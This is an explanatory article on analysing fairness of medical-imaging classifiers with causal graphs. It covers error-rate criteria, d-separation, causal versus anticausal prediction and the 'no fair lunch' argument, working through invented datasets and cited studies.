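# Using causal assumptions about how data arose to analyse fairness in medical imaging

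## Patient groups, error rates and causal graphs

Machine-learning models now help clinicians look for disease in X-rays, skin photographs, retinal images and brain scans. Fairness analysis in medical imaging is the study of whether these models work less well for some groups of patients than for others, and what to do if they do. The gaps can be large. *Addressing fairness in artificial intelligence for medical imaging* (Ricci Lara, Echeveste and Ferrante, 2022) cites work on diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in which a model trained on severely imbalanced data was 73% accurate for light-skinned patients and 60.5% accurate for dark-skinned patients.

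A gap in error rates between patient groups can have several causes, and the rates alone don't identify which one applies. The model may have had too few dark-skinned patients to learn from, the photographs of one group may have been poorer, or doctors may have graded them less accurately. Each cause would need a different remedy, so some researchers now begin by drawing a causal graph of how the data arose. The arrows in this diagram show which variables the analyst assumes cause which others. The approach goes back to *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020), which used such graphs mainly to explain why models fail when they move from the laboratory to the clinic. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) then applied them to fairness between patient groups.

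### From a scan to a call

An image classifier is a function that takes a scan X and returns a score R between 0 and 1. Its developers fit the function to past scans, each with a label Y that records the diagnosis. They usually want R to be the probability of a positive label. To act on a score, a clinic also needs a cut-off t. The prediction Ŷ is 1 (positive) if R is above t and 0 (negative) otherwise. A clinic that applies the same t to everyone has a shared threshold.

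*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies the common performance measures to ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX is a risk calculator and does not read pixels, but its scores become calls in the same way as an imaging model's. At a cut-off of 10%, its results for 894 women were as follows.

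| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive call | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Negative call | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of diseased patients with a positive call, here 414 of 434, or 95%. The false positive rate is the share of healthy patients with a positive call, 164 of 460, or 36%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients with a negative call, 64%. Positive predictive value is the share of positive calls that are correct, 414 of 578, or 72%. A doctor holding a positive result can use the positive predictive value directly, because it is calculated among women with a positive call. Sensitivity is calculated among women whose tumour was malignant, which nobody knows at the time of prediction.

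All three numbers depend on the cut-off, and Van Calster and colleagues insist that choosing it is a medical decision. A cut-off of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from several countries proposed values from 5% to 40%. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity and the false positive rate or leaves them unchanged.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on a cut-off. The women in the table form 434 × 460 = 199,640 pairs of one malignant and one benign case, and AUROC is the proportion of these pairs in which the malignant case has the higher score. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing every score by 100 would not change this value, because the ranking would stay the same, but no woman would then reach the 10% cut-off.

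Such a division would destroy calibration. A score is well calibrated if about 30% of patients who score 0.3 turn out to have the disease, and likewise for every other value. ADNEX ranked the women well but underestimated their risks. The dataset held 23% more malignant tumours than the sum of ADNEX's scores implied. Van Calster and colleagues suggest plotting calibration separately for each patient group as one check on fairness.

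### Three criteria for comparing groups

Let A be the sensitive attribute, the recorded characteristic that defines the groups, such as sex, age band or race. Researchers have proposed a long list of conditions that a fair model should meet. According to *The Fairness Field Guide*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan related many of them to three, which they named independence, separation and sufficiency. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of" and a vertical bar means "given".

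Demographic parity (independence) requires the same rate of positive predictions in every group: Ŷ ⊥ A, or P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). It fits medicine badly. Ricci Lara and colleagues imagine two groups of 20 patients, with eight cases of a disease in one group and four in the other. A classifier that makes no mistakes would call 40% of the first group positive and 20% of the second, which violates demographic parity. They allow that the criterion may suit lending or hiring. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object to it even in such settings, because a lender could choose applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still match the percentages.

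They instead propose equalised odds (separation), which requires the prediction to be independent of the group among patients with the same label (Ŷ ⊥ A | Y). For a yes-or-no diagnosis, this means equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates across groups. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal sensitivity. The perfect classifier in the example satisfies both.

Sufficiency reverses the roles of label and prediction. Slides from a University of Toronto course write it as Y ⊥ A | Ŷ, meaning that once the prediction is known, the group gives no further information about the label. Positive predictive value must then be equal across groups, and so must the share of negative predictions that are correct. The same condition can apply to the score, as Y ⊥ A | R. A score that is calibrated within every group meets this condition, because a score of 0.3 then means a 30% risk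 in every group. A score can also meet it without being calibrated, for example by understating the risk of every group by the same amount.

Equalised odds and sufficiency pull apart when the disease is more common in one group. Write π for prevalence, the share of patients with the disease. Then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + false positive rate × (1 − π)).

Suppose ADNEX kept its 95% sensitivity and 36% false positive rate in a second group of 1,000 women, where only 10% had a malignant tumour. It would make about 95 correct positive calls and 321 false ones. ADNEX would satisfy equalised odds across the two groups, yet a positive call would mean a 72% chance of cancer in the first group and 23% in the second. According to *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022), a blog post, no classifier can achieve both separation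 and sufficiency unless it is perfect or the groups have equal prevalence. The post adds that calibration by group is compatible with equal error rates. Equal error rates restrict only how many patients fall on each side of a cut-off, whereas separation of the score restricts its whole distribution.

In practice an auditor computes all these quantities against the label Y rather than the patient's true condition Z, which usually nobody observes directly. A label from a biopsy comes close to Z, but one from a hurried report may not. If the labels are less accurate for one group, a model can have equal sensitivity across groups when measured against Y but unequal sensitivity to the disease itself.

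### Arrows, paths and conditioning

Every criterion above depends only on how label, group and prediction vary together. Hardt and colleagues chose that restriction to avoid assumptions about what individual features mean. It also leaves out how a gap between groups arose, which a causal graph can represent. Six variables recur in the graphs for imaging data.

| Symbol | Name | Example: a brain-scan dataset |
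|---|---|---|
| A | Sensitive attribute | Age band |
| Z | Condition | Alzheimer's disease, present or absent |
| X | Image | The MRI scan |
| Y | Label | The diagnosis on record |
| S | Selection | Whether the scan entered the dataset |
| E | Environment | The hospital that supplied the scan |

An arrow Z → X means that forcing Z to a different value, with all else fixed, would change the distribution of X. The arrows must not form a loop. A missing arrow represents the strong assumption that neither variable directly affects the other, so any association between them must run through other variables. Three small patterns, which Castro and colleagues use as building blocks, show how associations pass between variables.

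The first pattern is the chain. A radiotherapy team outlines a prostate tumour on an MRI scan, which gives tumour → scan → outline. The tumour and the outline are associated only through the scan. Conditioning on a variable means comparing only cases that share its value, and conditioning on the scan removes the association, because a different tumour that produced the same image would not change the outline. This assumes that the annotator worked from the image alone. If the annotator also used knowledge of the tumour's grade, the graph needs another arrow, directly from tumour to outline, and the association remains after conditioning on the scan.

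A common cause also creates an association that disappears when we condition on that cause. Castro and colleagues describe prostate scans collected on a high-resolution research scanner, mostly from younger men, for a model that will later run on ordinary clinical scanners. The setting E affects both image quality and the age of the patients, and therefore their cancer risk. When images from both settings are pooled, image quality and cancer become associated although neither affects the other, and a model could learn to treat sharpness as evidence about cancer. Within either setting alone, that association disappears.

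A common effect, or collider, reverses the rule. Two independent causes of the same variable become associated when we condition on that variable. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 scans are blurred, that 10% of patients have the disease, and that blur is unrelated to disease. The curators of a dataset discard the blurred scans but keep those from diseased patients, because such cases are scarce. This leaves 800 sharp scans, 80 of them from diseased patients, and 20 blurred scans, all from diseased patients, so a blurred scan in the curated data always indicates disease. The graph is X → S ← Y, where X is blur, Y is disease and S is whether a scan was kept. The association arises because anyone who analyses the dataset has already conditioned on S = 1, whether they meant to or not.

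Larger graphs need a procedure called d-separation. The analyst lists every path between two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Conditioning on a chain variable or common cause blocks the path it is on. A collider blocks the path unless the analyst conditions on it or on something it causes, directly or indirectly. If every path is blocked, the graph implies that the two variables are independent given whatever the analyst conditioned on.

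In the brain scan example, age raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease (A → Z) and changes the look of the brain (A → X), while the disease affects both the scan (Z → X) and the diagnosis (Z → Y). Two paths connect age to the diagnosis: the chain A → Z → Y, and A → X ← Z → Y, which has a collider at the scan. With no conditioning, the chain is open, so age and diagnosis are associated. Conditioning on Z blocks both paths, which gives Y ⊥ A | Z: among patients who truly have the disease, old and young are equally likely to carry the diagnosis. A classifier that has only the scan conditions on X alone, which leaves the chain open and also opens the second path. The patient's age may then add information that the scan lacks.

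Adding an arrow A → Y to the graph represents doctors diagnosing older patients more readily. Conditioning on Z then no longer separates age from the label. Jones and colleagues classify group differences by whether A influences the condition (prevalence disparity), its appearance (presentation disparity) or the label (annotation disparity). To do this, they divide the image into features that the condition causes, X_Z, and features that reveal the group, X_A.

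### The equations behind the arrows

A graph states that one variable affects another without stating how. A structural causal model supplies the missing part. It gives each variable an equation that computes its value from its direct causes and a noise term, and the noise terms are independent of one another. For the four-arrow graph the equations are

A = N_A, Z = f_Z(A, N_Z), X = f_X(A, Z, N_X), Y = f_Y(Z, N_Y).

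The noise terms represent everything the analyst left out, such as genetics in N_Z and a patient's movement in the scanner in N_X. A labelling equation might be "Y = 1 if Z = 1 and N_Y is above 0.1", with N_Y uniform between 0 and 1. Doctors would then miss one diseased patient in ten, at random. If the threshold were 0.3 for patients under 60, the equation would depend on A, and the graph would need its fifth arrow, from A to Y.

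Together the equations determine how the variables vary jointly, and the joint probability splits into one factor per variable:

P(A, Z, X, Y) = P(A) · P(Z | A) · P(X | A, Z) · P(Y | Z).

The split is useful because each factor describes a separate mechanism, so an analyst can change one and keep the others fixed, which is called an intervention. For example, sending the scans to a more careful team of graders replaces f_Y but doesn't change the patients or their images. A randomised trial is also an intervention, because it replaces whatever used to decide who received treatment with random assignment. The analyst can also use the equations to answer counterfactual questions about one person, such as how this patient's scan would have looked at a younger age, by keeping the patient's noise terms, changing A and recomputing the rest. Jones and colleagues point out that counterfactuals require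 the strongest assumptions, since nobody can observe what would have happened.

### Which way the prediction runs

A classifier always predicts the label from the image, but the causal arrow between them may point either way. Castro and colleagues treat its direction as one of the first things to settle about an imaging task. Prediction is causal if the image causes the label (X → Y) and anticausal if the label, or the condition it records, causes the image (Y → X). The terms come from Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012). *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* illustrates anticausal prediction with handwriting, where a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image.

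Castro and colleagues treat an image as the cause of its label if digitally editing the image before anyone labels it could change the label. Such an edit could change the outline someone draws around a prostate tumour, so automatic segmentation is causal prediction. It could not change a biopsy result, because the pathologist examines tissue, not the image. Predicting biopsy-proven melanoma from a skin photograph is therefore anticausal, since the cancer produces the appearance. Predicting a dermatologist's verdict of "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant" from the same photograph is causal if the dermatologist reached that verdict by looking at the photograph.

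Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to classify as causal or anticausal. The image seems to cause the report, but the radiologist may also have seen blood tests or other results and relied on them more than on the scan. An expert's reading might also match biopsy results closely enough to serve as a proxy for the disease. Castro and colleagues accept that some cases have no single correct answer and ask researchers to state which assumption they made. Jones and colleagues analyse fairness with the graph X ← Z → Y, a looser form of the anticausal case in which the label is an imperfect record of the condition.

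The direction of causation matters because a cause and the mechanism that turns it into an effect tend to change separately. The way melanoma alters skin, for example, does not depend on how many people have melanoma. Schölkopf and colleagues assume that the distribution of the cause contains no information about the distribution of the effect given the cause, and that a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. Under this assumption, unlabelled images, which hospitals have in abundance, should in theory do little to improve a model in a causal task, because the mix of images contains no information about how annotators label them.

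The causal direction also affects which performance measures stay the same when a model moves between environments (E) with different kinds of patients, as van Amsterdam (2024) describes in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*. In anticausal prediction (E → Y → X), the environment changes how common the disease is but not how it looks in images. Sensitivity, false positive rate and AUROC depend only on the distribution of images given the label, so they stay the same, but calibration does not. In the paper's simulation, half of the hospital patients have the disease, compared with a fifth of those at a screening centre. By Bayes' rule, a score of 50% from a model perfectly calibrated at the hospital corresponds to a true risk of 20% at the centre. In causal prediction (E → X → Y), a perfectly calibrated model stays so after the move, but its AUROC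 generally changes.

The evidence for this pattern is suggestive. Using a published review of cardiovascular prediction models, van Amsterdam compared the AUROC in each original study with the AUROC in later validations, 1,170 of them for 342 models. The relative change varied about eight times as much for models that forecast future events, which are mostly causal, as for diagnostic models, which are mostly anticausal. However, only 16 of the validations concerned diagnostic models, and the review had no calibration figures, so it could not be used to test the claim about calibration. Many diagnostic models also mix causal directions because they include age, which is a cause of disease and not a symptom. Systematic reviews also find that sensitivity and specificity change with prevalence, which should not happen under a purely anticausal graph. The theory still helps interpret validation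 studies. If a diagnostic model keeps both its AUROC and its calibration at a new hospital, the most likely reason is that the new patients resemble the old ones, in which case the study has tested very little.

### Dataset bias and algorithmic bias

Developers usually train a classifier by empirical risk minimisation. They choose a loss ℓ that penalises wrong scores and search for the function f that minimises the average penalty on the training data, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). With a suitable loss, enough data and a flexible enough network, the result approaches P(Y = 1 | X) in that dataset. The formula has no term for the patient's group, the patient's true condition or the place where the model will be used.

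A disparity can therefore have two sources. Algorithmic bias is error that an imperfect model adds. A network may fit a small group badly because that group contributes little to the average loss, and Ricci Lara and colleagues note that the architecture, loss function and optimiser settings can all widen or narrow the gap between groups. Dataset bias is the disparity that would remain if the fit were perfect. If doctors at the training hospital missed a disease more often in women, a flawless model of their labels would too, provided it could tell from the scan which patients were women. Jones and colleagues consider dataset bias the more neglected problem, and a pressing one now that large networks often reach almost zero error on their training data.

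The usual check, testing on scans held back from training, does not protect against dataset bias, because the held-back labels contain the same misses and a model that repeats them is scored as correct. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) defines dataset bias so that even a model with no error on fresh data from the same source would reproduce it. If the retinopathy gap arose only from a shortage of dark-skinned patients, the bias was algorithmic, and adding more of their images should shrink it. If graders had also mislabelled those patients' images more often, part of the gap came from the dataset, and more images labelled by the same graders would preserve that part.

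## Why the data alone cannot show which disparities are unfair

A labelling error and a real difference between patient groups can produce identical data. In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 patients have scans, and 200 scans in each group show a certain sign. Doctors label all 200 patients with the sign as ill in group 1, but only 100 in group 2. They label everyone without the sign as healthy. A model flags every patient who has the sign.

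| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, labelled ill | 200 | 100 |
| Sign, labelled healthy | 0 | 100 |
| No sign, labelled healthy | 800 | 800 |
| Recorded sensitivity | 200/200 = 100% | 100/100 = 100% |
| Recorded false positive rate | 0/800 = 0% | 100/900 = 11.1% |

Measured against these labels, the model satisfies demographic parity, since it flags 20% of each group, and equal opportunity, since its sensitivity is 100% in both. It violates equalised odds because its false positive rates differ between the groups. An auditor would probably report that the model raises too many false alarms in group 2.

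### Two histories behind one table

Suppose that a harmless old scar looks just like the sign and is common in group 2. Of the 200 patients in group 2 who appear to have the sign, 100 have the disease and 100 have a scar. The doctors ran a further test and labelled everyone correctly, so the 100 apparent false alarms really are false alarms, and the true false positive rate in group 2 is 11.1%.

Suppose instead that the sign always means disease, so 200 patients in each group are ill, but the doctors recorded half of those in group 2 as healthy. Then the model has made no mistakes. Its actual false positive rate is 0% in both groups, and the apparent false alarms are ill patients whom the doctors missed.

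The two histories correspond to different causal graphs. The scar history has one arrow from the group to the condition (A → Z), because the disease is half as common in group 2, and another from the group to the image (A → X). In the missed-diagnosis history, the only arrow from the group goes to the label (A → Y).

A larger dataset would not help, because a million patients would show the same proportions. Mixtures of the two histories also fit the data. If the doctors missed m of the 100 disputed patients and the rest had scars, the true rate in group 2 is (100 − m)/(900 − m), which can be anywhere from 0% to 11.1%. Scars may even be equally common in both groups, with the doctors in group 1 mistaking them for disease, in which case the true rate is 11.1% in both. A biopsy of the disputed patients would resolve the question, but only by adding a new measurement of the condition to the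 table. A real dispute about chest X-ray models involves a similar ambiguity.

Hardt and colleagues proved that their own criterion, equalised odds, has this limitation. They describe two lending scenarios in which a person's group, A, and repayment, Y, are each coded as −1 or 1. In the first, group affects repayment, with 88% of one group repaying and 12% of the other. A financial record, X₂, equals Y plus random noise. The best possible score is A + X₂, which looks like profiling because it adds points for belonging to the group that repays more often. In the second scenario, group affects a person's wealth, X₃, and wealth alone determines the chance of repayment. The best possible score is X₃.

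Hardt and colleagues chose the distribution of wealth so that group, repayment and best score vary together in exactly the same way in both scenarios. Any test that uses only these three quantities must therefore give the same result for both. Both scores violate equalised odds, and subtracting A from either one makes it satisfy the criterion. The subtraction removes the profiling in the first scenario, but in the second it introduces a deduction for members of the wealthier group. Seeing the individual features doesn't resolve the ambiguity unless someone knows what the features mean or how they arose.

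*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla, Hardt and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposes asking what we want to assume about the process that generated the data, instead of asking which fairness criterion is right. *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (2018) likewise defines label bias causally, as a link from group to label "which is not warranted by ground truth". Under that definition, the table alone cannot show whether group 2's labels are biased, because it has no column for the ground truth.

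### The no fair lunch argument

In a 2024 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Jones and colleagues based a general argument about medical imaging on this ambiguity. They call the argument "no fair lunch", after Wolpert and Macready's "no free lunch" theorems.

The argument starts from a definition of fairness as performance in a particular setting. An analyst sorts the causal pathways from group to label into fair and unfair, partly by asking which would persist in an unbiased clinic, and then imagines a dataset without the unfair pathways. The fairest model is the one that would perform best on that dataset, even if nobody could collect it. This makes fairness a dataset shift problem, in which a developer trains a model on one distribution of patients and labels but needs it to work on another.

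In the invented example, the two histories imply different target datasets. If scars explain the table and the analyst considers that difference biological and legitimate, the target is the same as the training data, where 50% of group 2 patients with the sign are ill. If missed diagnoses explain the table, the target is a dataset with corrected labels, where 100% of those patients are ill.

The next premise is that no model performs best in every possible setting. This is a problem because, Jones and colleagues argue, the training data do not identify the setting that matters. For any dataset, someone could construct opposing causal graphs that fit the data equally well, with the same model appropriate under one graph and inappropriate under the other.

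The table can provide such a pair if the treatment is so risky that doctors want to give it only to patients with more than a 60% chance of illness. If the scans reveal which group a patient belongs to, ordinary training gives group 2 patients with the sign a score of 50%, so they go untreated. That decision is correct under the scar history, because half of them are healthy, but under the other history it denies treatment to 200 ill people.

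Jones and colleagues conclude that every method for measuring or reducing bias depends on causal assumptions about the dataset and ethical assumptions about which pathways a model should preserve. They attribute conflicts between fairness metrics to differences in these assumptions. Equal opportunity suits a setting where every pathway is fair and the target dataset matches the training data, while demographic parity makes more sense when unfair pathways have distorted the recorded rates of disease. An analyst who chooses between the two therefore makes an assumption about the target dataset, even if unintentionally.

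Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, reached a similar formulation outside medicine. They posit a "fair world" that researchers see only through a biased dataset, and define fairness as accuracy in the fair world. Their theorems show how much the correction depends on the type of bias. If a share m of ill patients in a group carry a healthy label and no healthy patient carries an ill one, then

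recorded risk = (1 − m) × true risk.

If the bias lies in who entered the dataset, and inclusion depends only on group and label, then the odds change by a constant factor δ for each group:

recorded odds = δ × true odds.

If the recorded risk is 50% and doctors missed half of the ill patients, the true risk is 100%. If doctors instead labelled everyone correctly, but the dataset includes every ill patient and only a quarter of the healthy ones, δ is 4 and the true risk is 20%. The two assumptions therefore require corrections in opposite directions.

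Favier and colleagues also warn that matching the groups' totals is not enough. An analyst who believed the second history could bring group 2 up to 20% ill by relabelling 100 of its 900 recorded healthy patients. If the analyst chose those 100 at random, only about 11 would have the sign. The dataset would then satisfy demographic parity, but its labels would be less accurate than before.

Analysts usually measure fairness and accuracy on data that may be biased, so an apparent trade-off between the two may not be real. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, cite a known result that if a classifier satisfies demographic parity, its error rates in two groups must add up to at least the difference in their prevalence. In the table, the recorded prevalences are 20% and 10%, so the error rates must total at least 10 percentage points.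 The model in the example has exactly this minimum, with no recorded errors in group 1 and a recorded error rate of 10% in group 2. But if doctors missed half of the disease in group 2, the true prevalences are equal, so the minimum is zero and the model actually makes no errors in either group.

### What the argument proves

The no fair lunch argument proves that some causal assumption is unavoidable. Hardt and colleagues' construction gives the argument rigorous mathematical support for tests that use only group, label and score, and the invented table shows that it applies to very simple imaging data. The argument does not depend on small samples or badly trained models.

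The argument does not show that analysts can find the right assumption, or that all graphs are equally credible. The fact that someone could construct an opposing graph reveals little about a particular dataset, because that graph may require a scar that no pathologist has ever seen. The theorems about performance across every possible setting also include settings that no hospital resembles. Medical knowledge can rule out many graphs, and data can rule out others. How much this narrows the choice depends on the imaging task, and the argument gives no general reason to expect that only one graph will remain.

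### The fundamental problem of causal fairness analysis

Jones and colleagues describe their argument as closely related to a problem that Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, had formulated for automated decisions in general. Their running example is admission to the University of California, Berkeley, where men were 14 percentage points more likely than women to get in. Let A be 1 for men and 0 for women, let D be 1 for applicants to science departments and 0 for arts and humanities, and let Y be admission. Their model is

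P(D = 1) = 0.5 + λA

P(Y = 1) = 0.1 + αA + βD.

Here α is the direct effect of gender on the decision, λ is its effect on the choice of department, and β is the advantage of applying to a science department. Men are admitted at an average rate of 0.1 + α + β(0.5 + λ) and women at 0.1 + 0.5β, so the gap is α + λβ. If α = 0, λ = 0.2 and β = 0.7, the university ignores gender, and the whole gap of 0.14 arises because women apply more often to departments with lower admission rates. If α = 0.14 and β = 0, the gap is also 0.14, but it comes entirely from direct discrimination, since the choice of department has no effect on admission.

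Plečko and Bareinboim call a measure *admissible* for a mechanism if it is zero whenever that mechanism is absent, so a non-zero value proves that the mechanism is present. The overall gap is not admissible for direct discrimination, because it can be 14 points when there is none. The fundamental problem of causal fairness analysis is to find separate measures for the direct route, the indirect route and any association due to common causes. Each measure must be admissible for its own mechanism, and together they must account for the overall gap. In this small model, α and λβ meet both conditions.

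An overall gap of zero is no more informative. If the base rate in the model rises from 0.1 to 0.2, λ and β stay at 0.2 and 0.7, and α is −0.14, the university admits 55% of men and 55% of women. Men are still 14 points less likely than women to get in within each department, but the effect of department choice offsets this in the overall rates.

The admissions example is easier than most imaging problems because the data include each applicant's department, which lets us tell its two explanations apart. Within each department, men and women have equal admission rates if the university ignores gender, but the gap of 14 points remains if it discriminates directly. Without the department column, we could not distinguish the two explanations. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) makes this point with a similar admissions case in which the observer sees the decision,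 the applicant's gender and features such as test scores. In imaging, the missing column is usually the patient's true condition Z.

Even if a dataset recorded every relevant variable, the analyst would still need assumptions. Plečko and Bareinboim rely on the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that observational data alone almost never determine what would have happened under different circumstances. They therefore ask the analyst to supply a causal graph. To make this easier, they offer a template that only requires sorting the variables into four groups: the sensitive attribute, the outcome, variables that the attribute may influence, and variables that it does not. The template still assumes that no hidden common cause links these groups.

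Plečko and Bareinboim ask how much each mechanism contributes to an existing gap, while Jones and colleagues ask which model would perform best if the unfair mechanisms were gone. Answering either question requires a causal graph from outside the data. Jones and colleagues think this problem may be manageable in fields where datasets share one causal structure and have unambiguous sources of bias. They doubt that medical imaging is such a field, since scanners, patient populations, clinical tasks and diagnostic routines all vary.

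### Equal error rates whatever the cause

One could instead require equal error rates in every case, whatever caused the disparity. Hardt and colleagues give the best argument for this requirement, which they call equalised odds. Under it, a model can do no better overall than it does for the group it serves worst. This shifts the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the organisation that uses the model, which then has a reason to collect better data about everyone. An outsider can also check the criterion without access to the model, which matters when a company keeps the model's workings secret. And a healthy patient who undergoes an unnecessary procedure because of a model's error may not care what caused the error.

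The incentive benefits patients in the scar history, because to lower the recorded false positive rate in group 2 without losing sensitivity, a developer has to find a feature that distinguishes scars from disease. In the history of missed diagnoses, the developer can lower the same rate by predicting which ill patients the doctors overlooked and leaving them unflagged. Papers on fairness metrics often acknowledge that labels might be biased, as *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observes, but rarely measure the bias.

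The developer could comply more easily by flagging 89 healthy patients in group 1 at random. Both groups would then have a recorded false positive rate of 11.1% and a sensitivity of 100%, but no patient would be better off. Researchers call this levelling down. Parikh and colleagues warn of the same risk with a training method that forces a model's internal features to have the same distribution in each group among people with the same label. On a standard dataset for predicting income, the method cut the gap in equalised odds from 0.28 to 0.08, but the gap in positive predictive value rose from 0.18 to 0.40 and AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.86. A rule requiring equal error rates has to specify which rates, and that choice favours some people over others.

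A further difficulty is that even the best possible model, built with perfect labels and plentiful data, may make more errors in one group than in another. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) worked out which fairness criteria such a model would satisfy under six simple graphs. Its scores were guaranteed to be independent of the group given the label under only one of them, where the disease causes the image, the groups differ only in how common the disease is, and the model does not use the group as an input. Under the other five, a disparity can arise from the task itself. For example, if a disease is harder to see in dense tissue and one group has denser tissue, even the best model may make more errors for that group.

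Someone who defends equal error rates can accept all this and still hold that equality matters in itself. That ethical position is coherent where labels come from biopsies and the dataset represents the patients the clinic will see. It doesn't require an explanation of how the gap arose, but it does assume that the label is equally accurate in every group, meaning that the graph has no arrow from A to Y. This assumption is much weaker than a full causal graph, and it is reasonable in some settings.

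### Raising the worst group's performance

Another proposal is to make the model as accurate as possible for each group, or for the group with the worst results, and accept whatever gap remains. This is appealing because it rules out levelling down and seems to need no view about causes.

However, "better" again means closer to the recorded labels. In group 2, flagging all patients with the sign and flagging none of them each produce 100 recorded errors. Both rules have a recorded accuracy of 90%, so a developer has no reason to prefer either. The rules are equally accurate if the labels are correct, but if the doctors missed half of the disease, flagging all patients with the sign is 100% accurate and flagging none is only 80% accurate.

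Jones and Glocker classify this approach as ignoring dataset bias, because it assumes that future patients and labels will follow the same distribution as the training data. To test the damage that biased labels can do, they took eleven combinations of a medical dataset and a sensitive attribute, relabelled a random 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy, trained disease classifiers on the altered data and tested them on the original labels. Accuracy fell for the mislabelled group when the images strongly revealed group membership, as chest X-rays do for sex, but there was no statistically significant loss when the images revealed it only weakly.

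Pfohl and colleagues are more sympathetic to the aim of accurate prediction for every group, and much of their analysis takes it as the goal. But they require that the data represent the intended patients, that the observations be free of bias, and that accurate prediction serve the fairness goal. When selection or measurement has distorted the data, they write, the resulting errors cannot be detected without knowledge of how the distortion arose. Maximising each group's performance therefore assumes a causal graph in which no unfair pathway reaches the dataset. It is a sound policy when that graph is correct.

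### The false authority of a wrong graph

The most practical worry is that a causal graph may make a guess look like a finding. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) warns that an error in the causal model can easily lead to wrong conclusions about fairness. *Fairness On The Ground* says that methods that try to cancel the causal paths behind label bias give results that are very sensitive to the structure of the graph, which in most cases nobody can verify empirically. Plečko and Bareinboim's own example includes such an abuse. Applicants sue the university, and after "a series of interviews and research" the applicants' "evil" data scientists present the court with the direct-discrimination model, which is false even though it reproduces the 14-point gap exactly.

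Jones and colleagues answer that all methods depend on such assumptions, so stating them at the start can only improve transparency. This is correct but incomplete. A hospital that drew the scar graph to excuse its model would be claiming that biopsies of the 100 disputed patients will find no disease, which others could check. Publishing only its false positive rates would not commit it to any such claim. Jones and colleagues add that even a failed attempt at a graph can expose gaps in what the researchers know and bring in experts from other fields.

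But transparency helps only readers who can judge the graph, and the reply does not show that analysts who draw graphs reach correct conclusions more often than those who don't. A tidy diagram in a published paper may well persuade people more than an unstated assumption. The risk is greatest when an analyst presents one graph and leaves out the alternatives. In the invented example, an honest analyst would report that the true rate of false positives in group 2 is 11.1% if scars explain the disputed cases and 0% if missed diagnoses do, and would ask for the biopsies.

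## Drawing the graph of how an imaging dataset came about

To draw a causal graph, an analyst starts with the dataset's history, which the images and labels alone do not reveal. Castro and colleagues advise researchers to find out how patients entered the dataset, which scanners the hospital used, who labelled the images and what else those people knew about the patients. Each variable in the graph should represent one clearly defined thing and not overlap with another. The graph can include variables that are not columns in the data, such as an "annotation policy" or a patient's true state of health, if they help explain how the data arose. After drawing a full version, the analyst compares its implications with medical knowledge and corrects the graph where they disagree.

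### Separating signs of disease from signs of the group

The graph for a collection of skin photographs with biopsy results begins with two arrows. Melanoma changes how the skin looks (Z → X) and leads a pathologist to record cancer (Z → Y). If the labels contained no mistakes, Y would equal Z and the graph would simplify to Y → X.

Suppose the sensitive attribute A is race. A photograph shows the pigmentation of the skin, so A must affect the image X. A single arrow A → X would not show whether race changes how the cancer looks or only how the skin around it looks. Jones and colleagues therefore divide the image into X_Z, the features that the disease Z causes, and X_A, the features that reveal the group. X_Z would include the lesion's shape and border, and X_A the pigmentation around it. The arrows are Z → X_Z and A → X_A. X_A can also include features that come from outside the body. If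 A is the patient's location and hospitals use different machines, X_A includes the marks that each machine leaves on the image.

This division is conceptual, since both kinds of feature can occupy the same pixels. Jones and Glocker warn that proving a method recovers X_Z from data requires fairly strong assumptions.

Jones and colleagues use the division to define a dataset without bias between groups. Their no-bias criterion is

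Y ⊥ X_A | X_Z, or equivalently P(Y | X_Z, X_A) = P(Y | X_Z).

The criterion requires that two lesions that look the same have the same chance of a cancer label, whatever the colour of the surrounding skin. When it holds, knowing the skin colour does not improve a perfectly fitted model's predictions. A badly trained model can still make more errors for one group, because the criterion describes only the data. A dataset can also violate it for medically sound reasons, so the criterion is not a test of fairness.

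### Three arrows that break the criterion

So far the graph has three arrows: A → X_A, Z → X_Z and Z → Y. No path connects X_A to Y, so the criterion holds. Adding an arrow from A to Z, X_Z or Y would create one, and d-separation determines whether that path is open once the model conditions on X_Z.

If the graph includes A → Z, it contains the path X_A ← A → Z → Y. This path has no collider and does not pass through X_Z, so it stays open when we condition on X_Z. Pigmentation helps predict race, which helps predict the risk of disease, which helps predict the label.

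With A → X_Z, the path is X_A ← A → X_Z ← Z → Y, which has a collider at X_Z. The collider closes the path unless the model conditions on X_Z, which a model that detects disease has to do. Signs of the group then carry no information about the label on their own, but they help in interpreting the signs of disease.

With A → Y, the path is X_A ← A → Y, and conditioning on X_Z does nothing to block it.

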